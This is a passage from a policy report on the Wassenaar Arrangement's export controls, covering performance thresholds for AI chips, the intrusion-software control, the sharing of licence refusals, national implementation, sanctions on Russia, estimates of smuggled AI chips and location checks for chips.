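| APP at a weight of 0.3 | 161 WT | 3 WT |
| APP at a weight of 0.9 | 482 WT | 9 WT |
| Low-precision speed of one chip | 1,979 trillion per second (8-bit) | about 13,500 trillion per second (4-bit) |
| TPP of one chip | 15,832 | about 54,000 |

The B300 server's APP is less than a fiftieth of the H100 server's, although each B300 chip has over three times the TPP of an H100. Nvidia cut the 64-bit speed and used the space on the chip for the low-precision arithmetic that AI customers want. At either weight, the H100 server is above the Wassenaar threshold of 70 WT and the B300 server is far below it. Counting the servers' ordinary processors would add a few WT to each, which does not change the result. The H100 server also stays above the threshold, at 82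 WT or more, if the calculation leaves out the chip's matrix units and uses its lower 64-bit speed of 34 teraFLOPS.

Whether a computer containing H100s is controlled depends on the rule for adding its processors' performance together. A computer with a single H100 would reach at most 60 WT, which is below the control threshold. A buyer could therefore fill a data centre with uncontrolled one-chip machines, although they would train large models more slowly than servers whose chips share memory.

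To fix this, members would have to change the measure rather than lower the threshold, because a threshold low enough to cover the B300 server would probably also cover many ordinary business servers with no AI chips. CTP had faults, but it took account of shorter numbers. Members dropped that feature in 2005, before anyone was training large AI models.

The list also has an entry for "neural computers", but it does not seem to cover ordinary AI chips. It applies to devices that imitate neurons and whose hardware changes the strength of its own connections in response to earlier data. In ordinary chips, software makes those changes.

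### The intrusion software control

Members have also written a control with no threshold that went wrong for a different reason. In December 2013 they added entries on "intrusion software", programs that evade or defeat a computer's defences to extract data or alter how it runs. European firms had been selling such tools to governments that used them to spy on dissidents. The drafters knew that if they listed the programs themselves, anyone crossing a border with an infected laptop would be exporting one, so they listed the systems for creating, controlling and delivering intrusion software, along with the know-how for developing it.

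Security researchers objected that this described their own work. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing a small program that exploits it, and such a program can fit the definition exactly. Sending the details to a foreign software company so it could fix the flaw might then require an export licence. So might paying a foreign researcher for a report, or testing a client's defences with professional tools. Attackers move quickly once they know of a flaw, so waiting several weeks for a licence could do real damage.

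The EU added the entries to its list around the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015 and asked for comments. Many companies, including Google and Facebook, criticised the draft, and the department shelved it. The United States then asked the other members to reopen a text it had accepted. They agreed to only small changes in 2016, but to a fuller revision in December 2017. The department published a rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision.

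The UK government's list includes the revised text. The control on know-how no longer applies to "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them) or "cyber incident response" (exchanging information needed to deal with an attack). Another note exempts software that only installs updates, if the system's owner has authorised them.

The 2013 definition was fairly clear about what a program had to do. But attackers and defenders write the same programs, and no technical property could separate them. Members therefore had to exempt certain activities, which comes close to the control by use that their guidelines advise against. The human rights aim also did not fit well with criteria about military capabilities, and those criteria did not include the control's effect on civilian security work.

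The procedure made the mistake harder to catch and correct. The Experts Group works in confidence, and most of the people who understood the problem saw the text only after the plenary had adopted it. Correcting the text required the same consensus as adopting it. If one member had insisted on keeping the old wording, the others could only have softened its effect through their own licensing rules.

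### Defining AI hardware

AI chips are easier to define than intrusion software. They are physical goods, a few firms design most of the advanced ones, and an exporter can calculate a chip's TPP from its datasheet. But TPP does not distinguish military from civilian uses, and any threshold will cover some products that raise no security concerns. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scores about 5,300, which is above the American threshold but below the British one. Two close allies using the same formula would therefore disagree about whether it needs a licence. Chip design know-how raises the same problem as intrusion software, because an engineer can email it abroad.

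The slow procedure is a bigger obstacle, since new generations of chips can easily come out before it finishes. A 2000 report by the US Congress's audit office, which Evans cites, collected ten alternatives to CTP. One was to tie the threshold to a common benchmark, so that it would rise without a new negotiation. This would suit a control meant to cover only the fastest chips at any time, but not one meant to keep a fixed amount of computing power from a particular buyer, since the threshold would rise every year. It also would not have fixed APP, whose problem was the kind of arithmetic it measured.

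Members can attach a "validity note" to entries that may become outdated. The note sets a date by which they must review the text, and if they do not, the earlier version returns. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, members attached a three-year note to a new entry on engine technology in 2021. Such a note would force regular review of a control on AI chips. Under consensus, it would also let any single member end the control by refusing to renew it, so a regime that used these notes would need to trust its members or use a different voting rule for renewals.

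Thresholds for chipmaking equipment can last longer, because physical limits change more slowly than chip designs. The Wassenaar list covers lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, if they use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres, so this entry covers them without a new threshold for each model.

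The generation just before those machines uses light of exactly 193 nanometres, and the list applies a second test to it. A machine is controlled if the smallest feature it can print is 45 nanometres or less, calculated as the wavelength multiplied by a constant of 0.35 and divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens gathers. The best of these older machines print through a layer of water and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives 50 nanometres, so they fall outside the control. The UK government has added a national entry that uses a constant of 0.25, which gives 36 nanometres for the same machines. They then need a licence if they also align successive layers precisely enough.

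## Licensing exports nationally and sharing refusals

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on which items need an export licence, but the Initial Elements make the decision to grant or refuse one the "sole responsibility" of each participating state. Members also promise "maximum restraint" towards the riskiest destinations, but each judges for itself which those are. A government can therefore meet its most concrete commitment, to require a licence for every listed item, while granting almost every licence.

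In COCOM, a government that wanted to sell one of the more sensitive items to the Soviet Union needed every other member's consent, so the strictest member could set the policy for all. Under national discretion, a buyer's access depends mostly on the most permissive supplier. One government may refuse a sale and another member may then approve an essentially identical one, which officials call undercutting.

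### What members report

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have agreed to tell each other about some of their licensing decisions. A notice that a state has refused an export licence is called a denial notification. The reporting rules for dual-use items cover only exports to non-members and vary by the item's tier.

| | Items only on the basic list | Items on the Sensitive or Very Sensitive List |
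|---|---|---|
| Refused licences | Totals, twice a year | Each refusal, preferably within 30 days and at most 60 days after it |
| Details of refusals | Item, quantity, number of licences, destination country, reason | Item, quantity, names and addresses of the buyer and any middlemen, stated use, reason |
| Approved licences or completed transfers | No report | Totals, twice a year, with item, quantity and destination country |
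| Approval of an essentially identical sale that another member refused in the past three years | No report | Each approval, preferably within 30 days and at most 60 days after it |

Members agreed to the undercutting rule as a compromise in July 1996, after their first plenary had broken down over the issue. The rule requires members only to report undercutting. The Initial Elements state that one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse similar sales.

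The rules give governments a lot of discretion. They have to report a refusal only if their reasons are "relevant to the purposes of the Arrangement", which each government judges for itself. The Initial Elements do not define "essentially identical", so a government could argue that a smaller order or a slightly different model is a new case. The totals for approved sales do not name the buyers. Members can ask each other for details through diplomatic channels, but the text does not require an answer. Members keep all of this information confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often they undercut each other's refusals.

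The Very Sensitive List has the same reporting rules as the Sensitive List, but members also promise "extreme vigilance" when licensing its items. The United States responded by removing these items from five of its licence exceptions, which let firms export without applying for a licence. The US made limited allowances for the EU, Japan and Canada, according to a guide for American exporters, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*.

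### One refused order under three sets of rules

Suppose a company in a non-member country orders 50 computers that are on the Sensitive List from a firm in state A, a member of the Arrangement. On day 0, state A refuses the licence because it suspects that the real user is a missile laboratory. On day 20, the company orders the same computers from a firm in state B, another member, and the firm applies for a licence there.

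State A notifies the other members on day 30. Officials in state B can then see who the buyer is and why state A refused. They may call their colleagues in state A but do not have to. On day 45 they approve the sale, and the computers leave five days later. State B should report its approval by day 75 and must do so by day 105. By then the computers may have been running for weeks, and state A can complain but cannot get them back.

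State A could also have taken the full 60 days to report its refusal. State B would then have approved the sale on day 45 without knowing about the refusal, and neither government would have missed a deadline. A buyer who expects a refusal to circulate therefore has a reason to hurry. A buyer can also benefit from waiting, because if state B approves the sale more than three years after the refusal, it no longer has to report the approval individually. The sale then appears only in a half-yearly total that does not name the buyer.

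If the computers were only on the basic list, state A would include the refusal in a half-yearly total that does not name the buyer, and state B would not have to report its approval. If members add AI chips to the list, the tier they choose will therefore determine whether they hear about undercutting.

COCOM controlled only sales to communist countries, so the buyer would have to be in one. State B, which favours the sale, sends an exception request to Paris on day 45. The other members have until day 63 to decide, or day 77 if they take the two extra weeks. State A objects, which blocks the sale even if state B still favours it. This assumes that the computers are among the more sensitive items and that state B submits the case, which France did not do with its metal presses.

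The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a rule that falls between these two. In 1992 its members agreed not to approve a dual-use sale that another member had refused without first consulting that member. The rule appears in the group's account of itself, which the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). If the 50 computers were on the group's dual-use list, state B would have to consult state A between day 30, when the notice arrives, and day 45, when it wants to approve the sale. State A could explain its suspicions before the computers shipped. State B could still go ahead, because the group takes no collective decisions on licences. The rule also depends on prompt notices, since state B cannot consult anyone about a refusal it has not heard of.

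In June 1992, Russia accepted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines and the memorandum for implementing them, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1992), published by the American Society of International Law. It therefore already belonged to a group with a duty to consult when it joined Wassenaar, which adopted a weaker rule. One likely reason for the difference is that nuclear suppliers mostly agree on whom to refuse. The group reports that almost all its members' refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. Wassenaar's members have no comparable test for a dangerous buyer of computers or lasers, and a government that expects to disagree with the others has less reason to want a consultation.

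The length of Wassenaar's list is probably not the obstacle, because the European Union's duty to consult covers its whole dual-use list, including the Wassenaar entries. If states A and B were both EU members, state B would have to check for earlier refusals and consult state A before deciding. State A would have 10 working days to say whether it considered the two sales essentially identical, or up to 30 if the governments needed more information. If it did not reply, state B could treat the sale as a new case. State B could approve the sale over state A's objection, but would have to explain why to the other members and the European Commission. The government that issued an EU refusal reviews it every three years, and the refusal stays valid unless that government revokes it.

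Unlike Wassenaar's 42 members, EU members share a body of law. But the EU rule leaves the final decision with each government, so governments can be required to consult before the goods leave and still decide for themselves.

### How a change reaches national law

National discretion also affects timing. The Initial Elements set no deadline for putting a change to the list into national law.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security amends its own control list and publishes the new text in the Federal Register. It can put a rule into force the day it is published and take comments afterwards, as it did with Wassenaar's first dual-use list. Members had agreed to apply that list from 1 November 1996, but the Bureau's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items* (1998) took effect on 15 January 1998, more than 14 months later.

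In the EU, the European Commission updates one list for all member states. It consults experts from each country and then adopts a delegated act, a type of law the Commission can make itself within limits set by the EU's legislators. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have two months to object and can extend this by another two. If neither objects, the new list enters into force. The December 2024 changes took eleven months to reach EU exporters, and the basic objection period accounts for only two of those months.

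Japan keeps its control list in a cabinet order, the Export Trade Control Order, and its trade ministry sets the detailed technical thresholds in a separate ordinance. *Countries having adopted the EU dual-use list as national control list* (Michel and Paile, 2021), a table compiled at the University of Liège, shows that the Japanese list contains everything on the regimes' lists and some further items. But Japan sorts the items into its own 15 categories, so officials have to find the right place for each change and cannot just copy in the Wassenaar text.

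Firms in different member states therefore spend most of an ordinary year under different lists. After the December 2024 plenary, for example, EU exporters worked under the old list until 15 November 2025, and less than three weeks later the next plenary adopted another set of changes. Firms in the slower countries can keep selling without a licence for some months after members tighten a control, but when members loosen one, they must keep applying for licences that their competitors no longer need.

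A gap can last much longer if a government reconsiders. The EU's controls on intrusion software applied more than seven years before the American ones, which took effect in March 2022. Gaps can also open inside the EU, because some member states have national lists in addition to the common one. Experts at an October 2023 meeting, summarised in the European Studies Unit's *A new configuration of strategic trade control regimes* (2024), warned that these national lists increase the risk of undercutting, since goods cross the EU's internal borders without checks.

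### Countries that copy the list

Many governments outside the Arrangement also use its control list, usually by copying the EU's, which combines the lists of all four export control regimes. In *Research on countries that have adopted the EU dual-use control list*, Michel and Paile identify about twenty such governments, including Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, Pakistan and Serbia. They describe their table of these governments as a first draft and are almost certain that more states use the EU list.

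Governments copy the EU list in different ways. Panama adopted the list and its future amendments in 2018, so EU changes apply there automatically. The Philippines updates its list after each EU update and keeps a separate annex for items it has chosen to control independently. In Singapore and Malaysia, a minister has to issue a new order before changes take effect. A threshold that Wassenaar delegates negotiate can therefore become Philippine law about a year later, although the Philippines had no part in the negotiations.

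States copy these lists partly to meet a legal duty. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have controls that prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. The resolution does not cover conventional weapons, so a state could comply without most of Wassenaar's entries. But the EU list comes as a single package, and adopting all of it is easier than picking out the parts the resolution requires. The EU and the United States also help other countries build export control systems, which usually involves adopting a version of a regime's list, as Brockmann and Héau point out. Governments are still writing such laws. Kenya's parliament, for example, received a bill on strategic goods in 2026, according to Mzalendo's *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (2026).

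Copying the Arrangement's control lists also saves work, since few small countries employ enough engineers to write more than a thousand technical entries and revise them every year. The Arrangement makes copying easier by publishing its lists and briefing non-members on the changes. Nearly 20 governments and other partners attended such a briefing in 2023.

Commercial interest probably matters as well, because a supplier state is more willing to license a sale if it trusts the buyer's country to stop the goods from being passed on. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), suppliers should consider whether weak export controls in the receiving country create a risk of resale. A country that wants to import advanced machines or chips therefore has a reason to adopt controls that its suppliers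 recognise.

Non-members' copying of the control list may be the Arrangement's largest effect. Members can ignore each other's refusals, and many would control sensitive technology even without the Arrangement. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, however, would be much less likely to require a licence for the same lasers and computers, defined in the same words, without a common list to copy. Both are trading centres where a buyer might look for goods that a member had refused to sell, so their controls reduce foreign availability. It is harder to say how much credit the Arrangement deserves, because the Security Council created the legal duty and the EU and the United States did much of the persuading.

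Countries that copy the list also copy its mistakes. In Hong Kong, too, the newest AI servers can fall below the computer threshold.

Countries that adopt the list may not keep it current. In 2021 the latest versions Michel and Paile could find dated from 2002 in Moldova, 2008 in Albania and 2014 in Jordan. An old list lacks newer technologies and can also be too strict. The computer threshold was 0.75 WT in 2008 and is 70 WT today, so a country that still applied the old figure would require licences for many ordinary servers.

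A control list may also have no working law behind it. Thailand published a control list in 2015, before the regulation that would give it legal force. A country also needs officials who can assess applications and customs officers who can recognise controlled items. Even with all of these, its government may approve sales that most members would refuse. Claims of compliance may also go unchecked. For example, states outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group can formally declare that they follow its guidelines, but neither the group nor its members verify these declarations.

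Non-members also do not take part in the exchange of refusals. If the buyer of the 50 computers had turned to a firm in Singapore instead of state B, the firm would still have needed a licence. But state A's notice would have gone only to the Arrangement's members, who treat it as a confidential diplomatic communication. Unless state A warned Singapore directly, the officials handling the application would not have known that another government had already refused to license a sale to this buyer.

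## Checking whether the controls hold

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no inspectors or auditors, and a member that licenses carelessly faces no penalty. It relies on national officials to notice when an exported item is diverted to a user or use that the licence did not allow.

Wassenaar members have a yearly meeting of their licensing and enforcement officers instead of inspections, and the officers keep in touch between meetings, according to slides by the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members have also adopted about 25 non-binding guides, including one on enforcement from 2000. In a Bureau of Export Administration press release that year, a US official said the enforcement guide showed that other countries shared the American view of enforcement.

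The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) covers most of what a careful government would do. It recommends that officials confirm who the buyer is before they issue a licence, obtain a promise not to re-export, examine shipments at the border and check afterwards that the goods arrived, with site visits where necessary. It also recommends penalties high enough to deter violations. If Japanese officials had examined Toshiba Machine's shipments in this way, they might have noticed that the machines did not match the licence. But the compendium only collects practices that various members already followed. It recommends many of the stricter ones only "as appropriate", so a government that never visits a buyer has not broken any commitment.

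### What American auditors found

Members keep their notices to each other confidential, but the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has analysed the State Department's data on them. GAO's *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002) reviewed all four regimes and found that Wassenaar members reported refusals on time in only about 36% of cases between 1997 and 2001. In each regime, between 45% and 65% of members had never reported a refusal. Three countries sent 66% of the 951 notices across the four regimes.

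A government may report no refusals simply because it receives few applications. Officials in Australia, France and Japan also discouraged exporters from applying when they expected to refuse, so there was no refusal to report, and other members never learned that a suspicious buyer was looking for the item. The United States had not told the Australia Group about 27 refusals. Wassenaar's Secretariat objected that any analysis would be flawed until staff had entered all the notices into a new database in early 2003. The figures are more than twenty years old, and electronic reporting has probably made notices faster since then.

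Reports on approved sales were even less useful. US officials told the auditors that the half-yearly totals were too general to show who had received an item or whether one member had undercut another. In a review of chipmaking equipment earlier that year, GAO had found that the reports did not specify what the machines could do or what the buyers wanted them for. A member could therefore have reported every sale on time without helping the others judge how fast a country's chip industry was advancing.

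Nobody made sure that new members had working controls, either. Argentina joined Wassenaar in 1996 but had no controls on dual-use exports in force until June 2000.

Members of an export control group sometimes agree that one of them is breaking a commitment but cannot stop that member. In December 2000, 32 of the 34 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group declared that a planned Russian shipment of nuclear fuel to India's Tarapur reactors would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia cited a safety exemption and sent the fuel the next month. Several governments protested in diplomatic notes, which was all the group's rules allowed them to do.

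The State Department replied that GAO had found no shortcomings that mattered much for non-proliferation. Experts told GAO that the regimes had achieved some successes, such as helping to end missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil and Egypt. But governments had also used other kinds of pressure in those cases, so GAO could not determine how much the regimes had contributed. Neither the regimes nor the governments GAO contacted had set criteria for measuring their contribution.

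Fan, Handley and Limão (2026), in *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports*, applied a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance, to data from 1965 to 2010. Members of the same regimes traded considerably more with each other than with non-members, and the difference was about as large as that for countries with a preferential trade agreement. The extra trade may be a reason to join a regime, but countries that join the same regimes are often close partners anyway, and a model can only partly allow for that. The estimate covers total trade, so it cannot show whether members sold fewer dual-use items to dangerous buyers.

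### Controlled goods in Russia

The restrictions on Russia are easier to evaluate, because many governments imposed them at about the same time and customs data show how trade changed afterwards. In 2022 the United States, the EU and ten like-minded states restricted a wide range of exports to Russia and Belarus. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a SIPRI survey by Bromley, Maletta and colleagues, describes these as the most far-reaching restrictions on a major industrialised state since the Cold War. In the same survey, Kolja Brockmann writes that the governments based them partly on the regimes' control lists. Each government acted under its own law, so none could veto what the others did.

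The coalition's membership differs from the Wassenaar Arrangement's by more than the absence of Russia. The KSE Institute (2026), a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, counts Singapore and Taiwan as part of the coalition, although neither belongs to the Arrangement. India and Turkey belong to the Arrangement but not to the coalition.

Coalition governments drew up a Common High Priority list of the goods that matter most to Russia's arms industry. It has 50 product types, from the microelectronics in missiles to precision machine tools, according to *Export Controls Have Reduced but Not Eliminated Russia's Access to War-Critical Technology* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026). The list uses customs codes, so researchers can follow the goods in trade statistics. They cannot do this for most Wassenaar entries, because customs officers do not record a laser's bandwidth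 or a computer's APP.

KSE Institute's *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (2024) covers almost 2,800 foreign components from Russian equipment that Ukraine captured or destroyed, including Kinzhal missiles and Shahed drones. The parts show that Russian arms makers depended on foreign electronics. They are weaker evidence that the controls failed, because a maker's name on a chip does not show when Russia bought it or through whom, and some parts may have been in stock before 2022.

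Using customs data, Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024) found that Russia's imports of controlled battlefield goods dropped after the invasion but surged from mid-2022 to nearly their earlier level. Most came through mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan also imported far more technology than before, much of it probably for Russia. EconPol (2024), a network of European economists, attributes a later decline in Russia's imports partly to US executive orders that worsened existing payment problems. The KSE Institute found that by 2026 imports of the priority goods had fallen by more than half in value. The studies do not all cover the same goods, which may explain part of the difference between their findings.

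Russia also pays more for the sanctioned goods it gets. *From sanctions to price surges*, by Iikka Korhonen and Heli Simola of the Bank of Finland (2025), compares the prices charged to Russia and to other buyers. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese prices for sanctioned goods rose 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024 but only 9% for other buyers, and that Turkish exporters charged Russia 25 to 55% more than they charged others. The value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so the price per unit roughly doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2). Someone looking only at the value would have concluded that the controls had failed.

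A switch to better models is probably not the main reason for the higher unit prices, because EconPol found that Russia had moved to lower-quality suppliers. *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that the premium was still growing in 2026.

A coalition can therefore seriously disrupt a buyer's supply without consensus in a regime. The coalition did not cut Russia off, because China makes many of the same goods and did not join. Turkey's role is awkward for the Arrangement because members report only exports to non-members, so Turkey did not have to report sales to Russia, a fellow member.

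The coalition also depended on the United States. A Turkish or Chinese bank could ignore a Norwegian export rule more easily than an American threat to its dollar business. When American policy changed in 2025, Western states' arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*.

### Smuggled AI chips

The United States, acting outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A multilateral regime for AI hardware would have to deal with the same smugglers. China cannot replace the best chips as easily as Russia could replace ball bearings, which makes smuggling more profitable. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so smugglers have little to fear once the chips arrive.

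The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists allege went missing outside China, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number to account for allegations that may be wrong and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each one probably sells, which gave about 700,000. To get the combined figure, it averaged simulated results from the two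 methods, with more weight on the first.

Two earlier estimates give lower central figures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced one for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. CNAS (2025) used evidence such as 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The table shows the estimates in thousands of H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

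| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103 (13–599) | – | 159 (64–419) |
| 2025 | – | 312 (176–565) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| Both years | – | 452 (194–1,300) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is less reassuring. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's second method borrows from the CNAS model. Epoch AI's first method depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected, which is close to a guess. Its central value of about 25% is influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two unproven cases also make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged chips.

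The larger case concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three people connected to the firm, including a co-founder, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). Prosecutors allege that servers worth $2.5 billion went to a front company that was passing them on to China, and that $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, though Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

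Cases that prosecutors brought in 2025 were much smaller. One, against the company Hao Global, involved 1,776 chips that, according to a plea deal, reached China. Another involved 400 older A100 chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted chips in procurement contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes from July 2025 to January 2026, often within large orders for many products. That is a tiny number next to 660,000, but the contracts are some direct evidence from the buyers themselves.

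Nvidia's position has changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, according to an opinion article in CyberScoop. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. He said this happens further down the supply chain, after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer makers and they have sold the servers to data centres and cloud companies. Nvidia often does not know the final users because they are not its customers.

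Nvidia says it has complied with the law, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. This could be true even if customers Nvidia trusted diverted many chips. He had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and said Nvidia was still investigating. Nvidia has created new compliance and intelligence posts, but Huang argued that no company could stop smuggling alone.

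### Location checks and data-centre reports

Huang also told the senators about Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia technology that helps verify the identity and location of chips after they leave its immediate customers. In one common proposal for checking a chip's location, a trusted server sends a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the physical limit on signal speed allows.

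Such a check could distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not Hong Kong from Shenzhen, which is just across the border. Its main advantage over a site visit is that it can run all the time. One $120 million order in Epoch AI's table was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still counts it as diversion. With regular location checks, Nvidia could have noticed a gap like Megaspeed's within days. A gap alone does not prove smuggling, since the missing chips might be in storage.

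The checks would miss chips that never connect to an outside network, and a smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could answer the checks from another location. Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries may not accept the technology. Smugglers will decline it if it stays voluntary. Governments could make it a licence condition, but that would not help with chips that are already missing.

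Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and every chip will pass the check. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out this kind of use, which was generally legal at the time.

Data-centre reporting could fill part of this gap. Operators would tell a government how many controlled chips they have and who rents them, and officials could compare the answers with exporters' shipping records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes a step towards this by requiring data centres to investigate their customers. But a customer can rent through a shell company to hide its identity, and an operator that is helping to evade the controls can lie. Without spot checks, the reports would be no more reliable than Toshiba Machine's false licence application.

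Reporting and location checks together would show whoever holds the data where much of the world's AI computing power is. Under current arrangements, the holders would mostly be Nvidia and the US government. Other supplier states would have to trust American accounts of where the chips are, and buyers might worry that the US could use the data for commercial or military purposes. Each host country could hold its own data instead, but a government that profits from transit trade has little reason to look closely. The Arrangement's small Secretariat would also be a poor choice, because Russia is a member of the Arrangement.

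## What Russia has blocked since 2022

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement changed their control lists every year from 2022 to 2025, despite Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Over the same period they failed to agree on several of their most ambitious proposals, including controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. The failures are harder to document than the successes because members meet in confidence. After each plenary the chair publishes a short statement with examples of what members agreed on, but none of these statements mentions a failed proposal or a veto. Outsiders know about the failures from officials speaking elsewhere and from researchers, mainly at SIPRI.

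### The plenaries from 2021 to 2025

The table combines the chairs' statements with the yearly surveys by Kolja Brockmann and other SIPRI researchers.

| Plenary | Added | Relaxed, revised or removed | Known to have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (cancelled, but members still agreed on changes) | Design software for high-end components; more metallic and organic substrates | Relaxed: fast computers, some lasers, radars now common in cars | None reported |
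| 30 November–1 December 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | Revised: fast computers, some lasers, grenades, satellite-navigation jammers, inertial measurement equipment | No agreement yet on quantum technology, additive manufacturing, communications interception or drone jamming |
| 30 November 2023 | Equipment for making certain electronic components | Revised: high-performance electronics. Clarified: sonar, optical sensors, rocket propulsion, encryption | US proposals on quantum technology; no agreement on other key emerging technologies |
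| 4–5 December 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for making metal alloy powders | Clarified: directed-energy weapons, control systems for submersibles, some wafers for chipmaking | Items not named |
| 3–4 December 2025 | None mentioned | Revised: lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment, paragliders, ceramic composites. Removed: some temperature sensors, underwater vision and light systems | Several additions, not named |

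The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, with South Korea in the chair. By 5 December the Arrangement had not published an outcome.

Russia has not blocked all changes to the control list. Members submitted 105 proposals in 2022, compared with Evans's average of about 60 a year in the 2000s. Nine months after the invasion, they agreed on new controls that included submarine motors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). They also removed the validity notes from three earlier entries, on sub-orbital craft, interception technology and digital investigation tools. Russia could have let these controls lapse by withholding its consent.

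Some later additions came close to the subjects on which members failed to agree. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) records a new control on equipment for producing certain electronic components. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) records another, on the technology for making metal alloy powders used in high-performance additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. Members did not agree on the wider controls on additive manufacturing that some of them wanted.

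The 2025 statement is the first in this period in which the chair mentioned no new control. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the revised laser entries cover types common in the car, shipbuilding and aerospace industries. The chair did not specify whether the revisions tightened or loosened the controls. Members removed the sensors and underwater systems from the list because they decided these no longer had military significance.

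### The evidence for each veto

Quantum computers could one day break common forms of encryption, and Russia reportedly blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies. The evidence for this is fairly direct. Brockmann and Héau cite a public talk by Alan Estevez, then head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, who was in a good position to know but represented one side of the dispute.

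In March 2023 the Dutch government announced that it would propose a Wassenaar control on advanced chipmaking equipment, based on its own new national rules. The Dutch trade minister said that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block the proposal. The official evidence from the time about Russia's role is limited to that forecast. Without a new entry, the best lithography machines of the generation before extreme ultraviolet remain outside the Wassenaar list.

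A more complete list of blocked items appeared in October 2025, when the EU was adding some of them to its own control list. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) summarises a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The EU's additions included quantum computers, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, advanced computing chips, additive manufacturing machines, high-temperature coatings and peptide synthesisers. The inclusion of advanced computing chips is the closest thing in the public record to evidence of a Russian veto on AI chips.

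Russia probably did not block every item on that list, because the same EU update also included changes that the regimes had agreed on. Peptide synthesisers, which build short chains of amino acids, fit the work of the Australia Group, where Russia has no vote. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* more cautiously describes the extra items as responses to risks on which the regimes could not agree unanimously.

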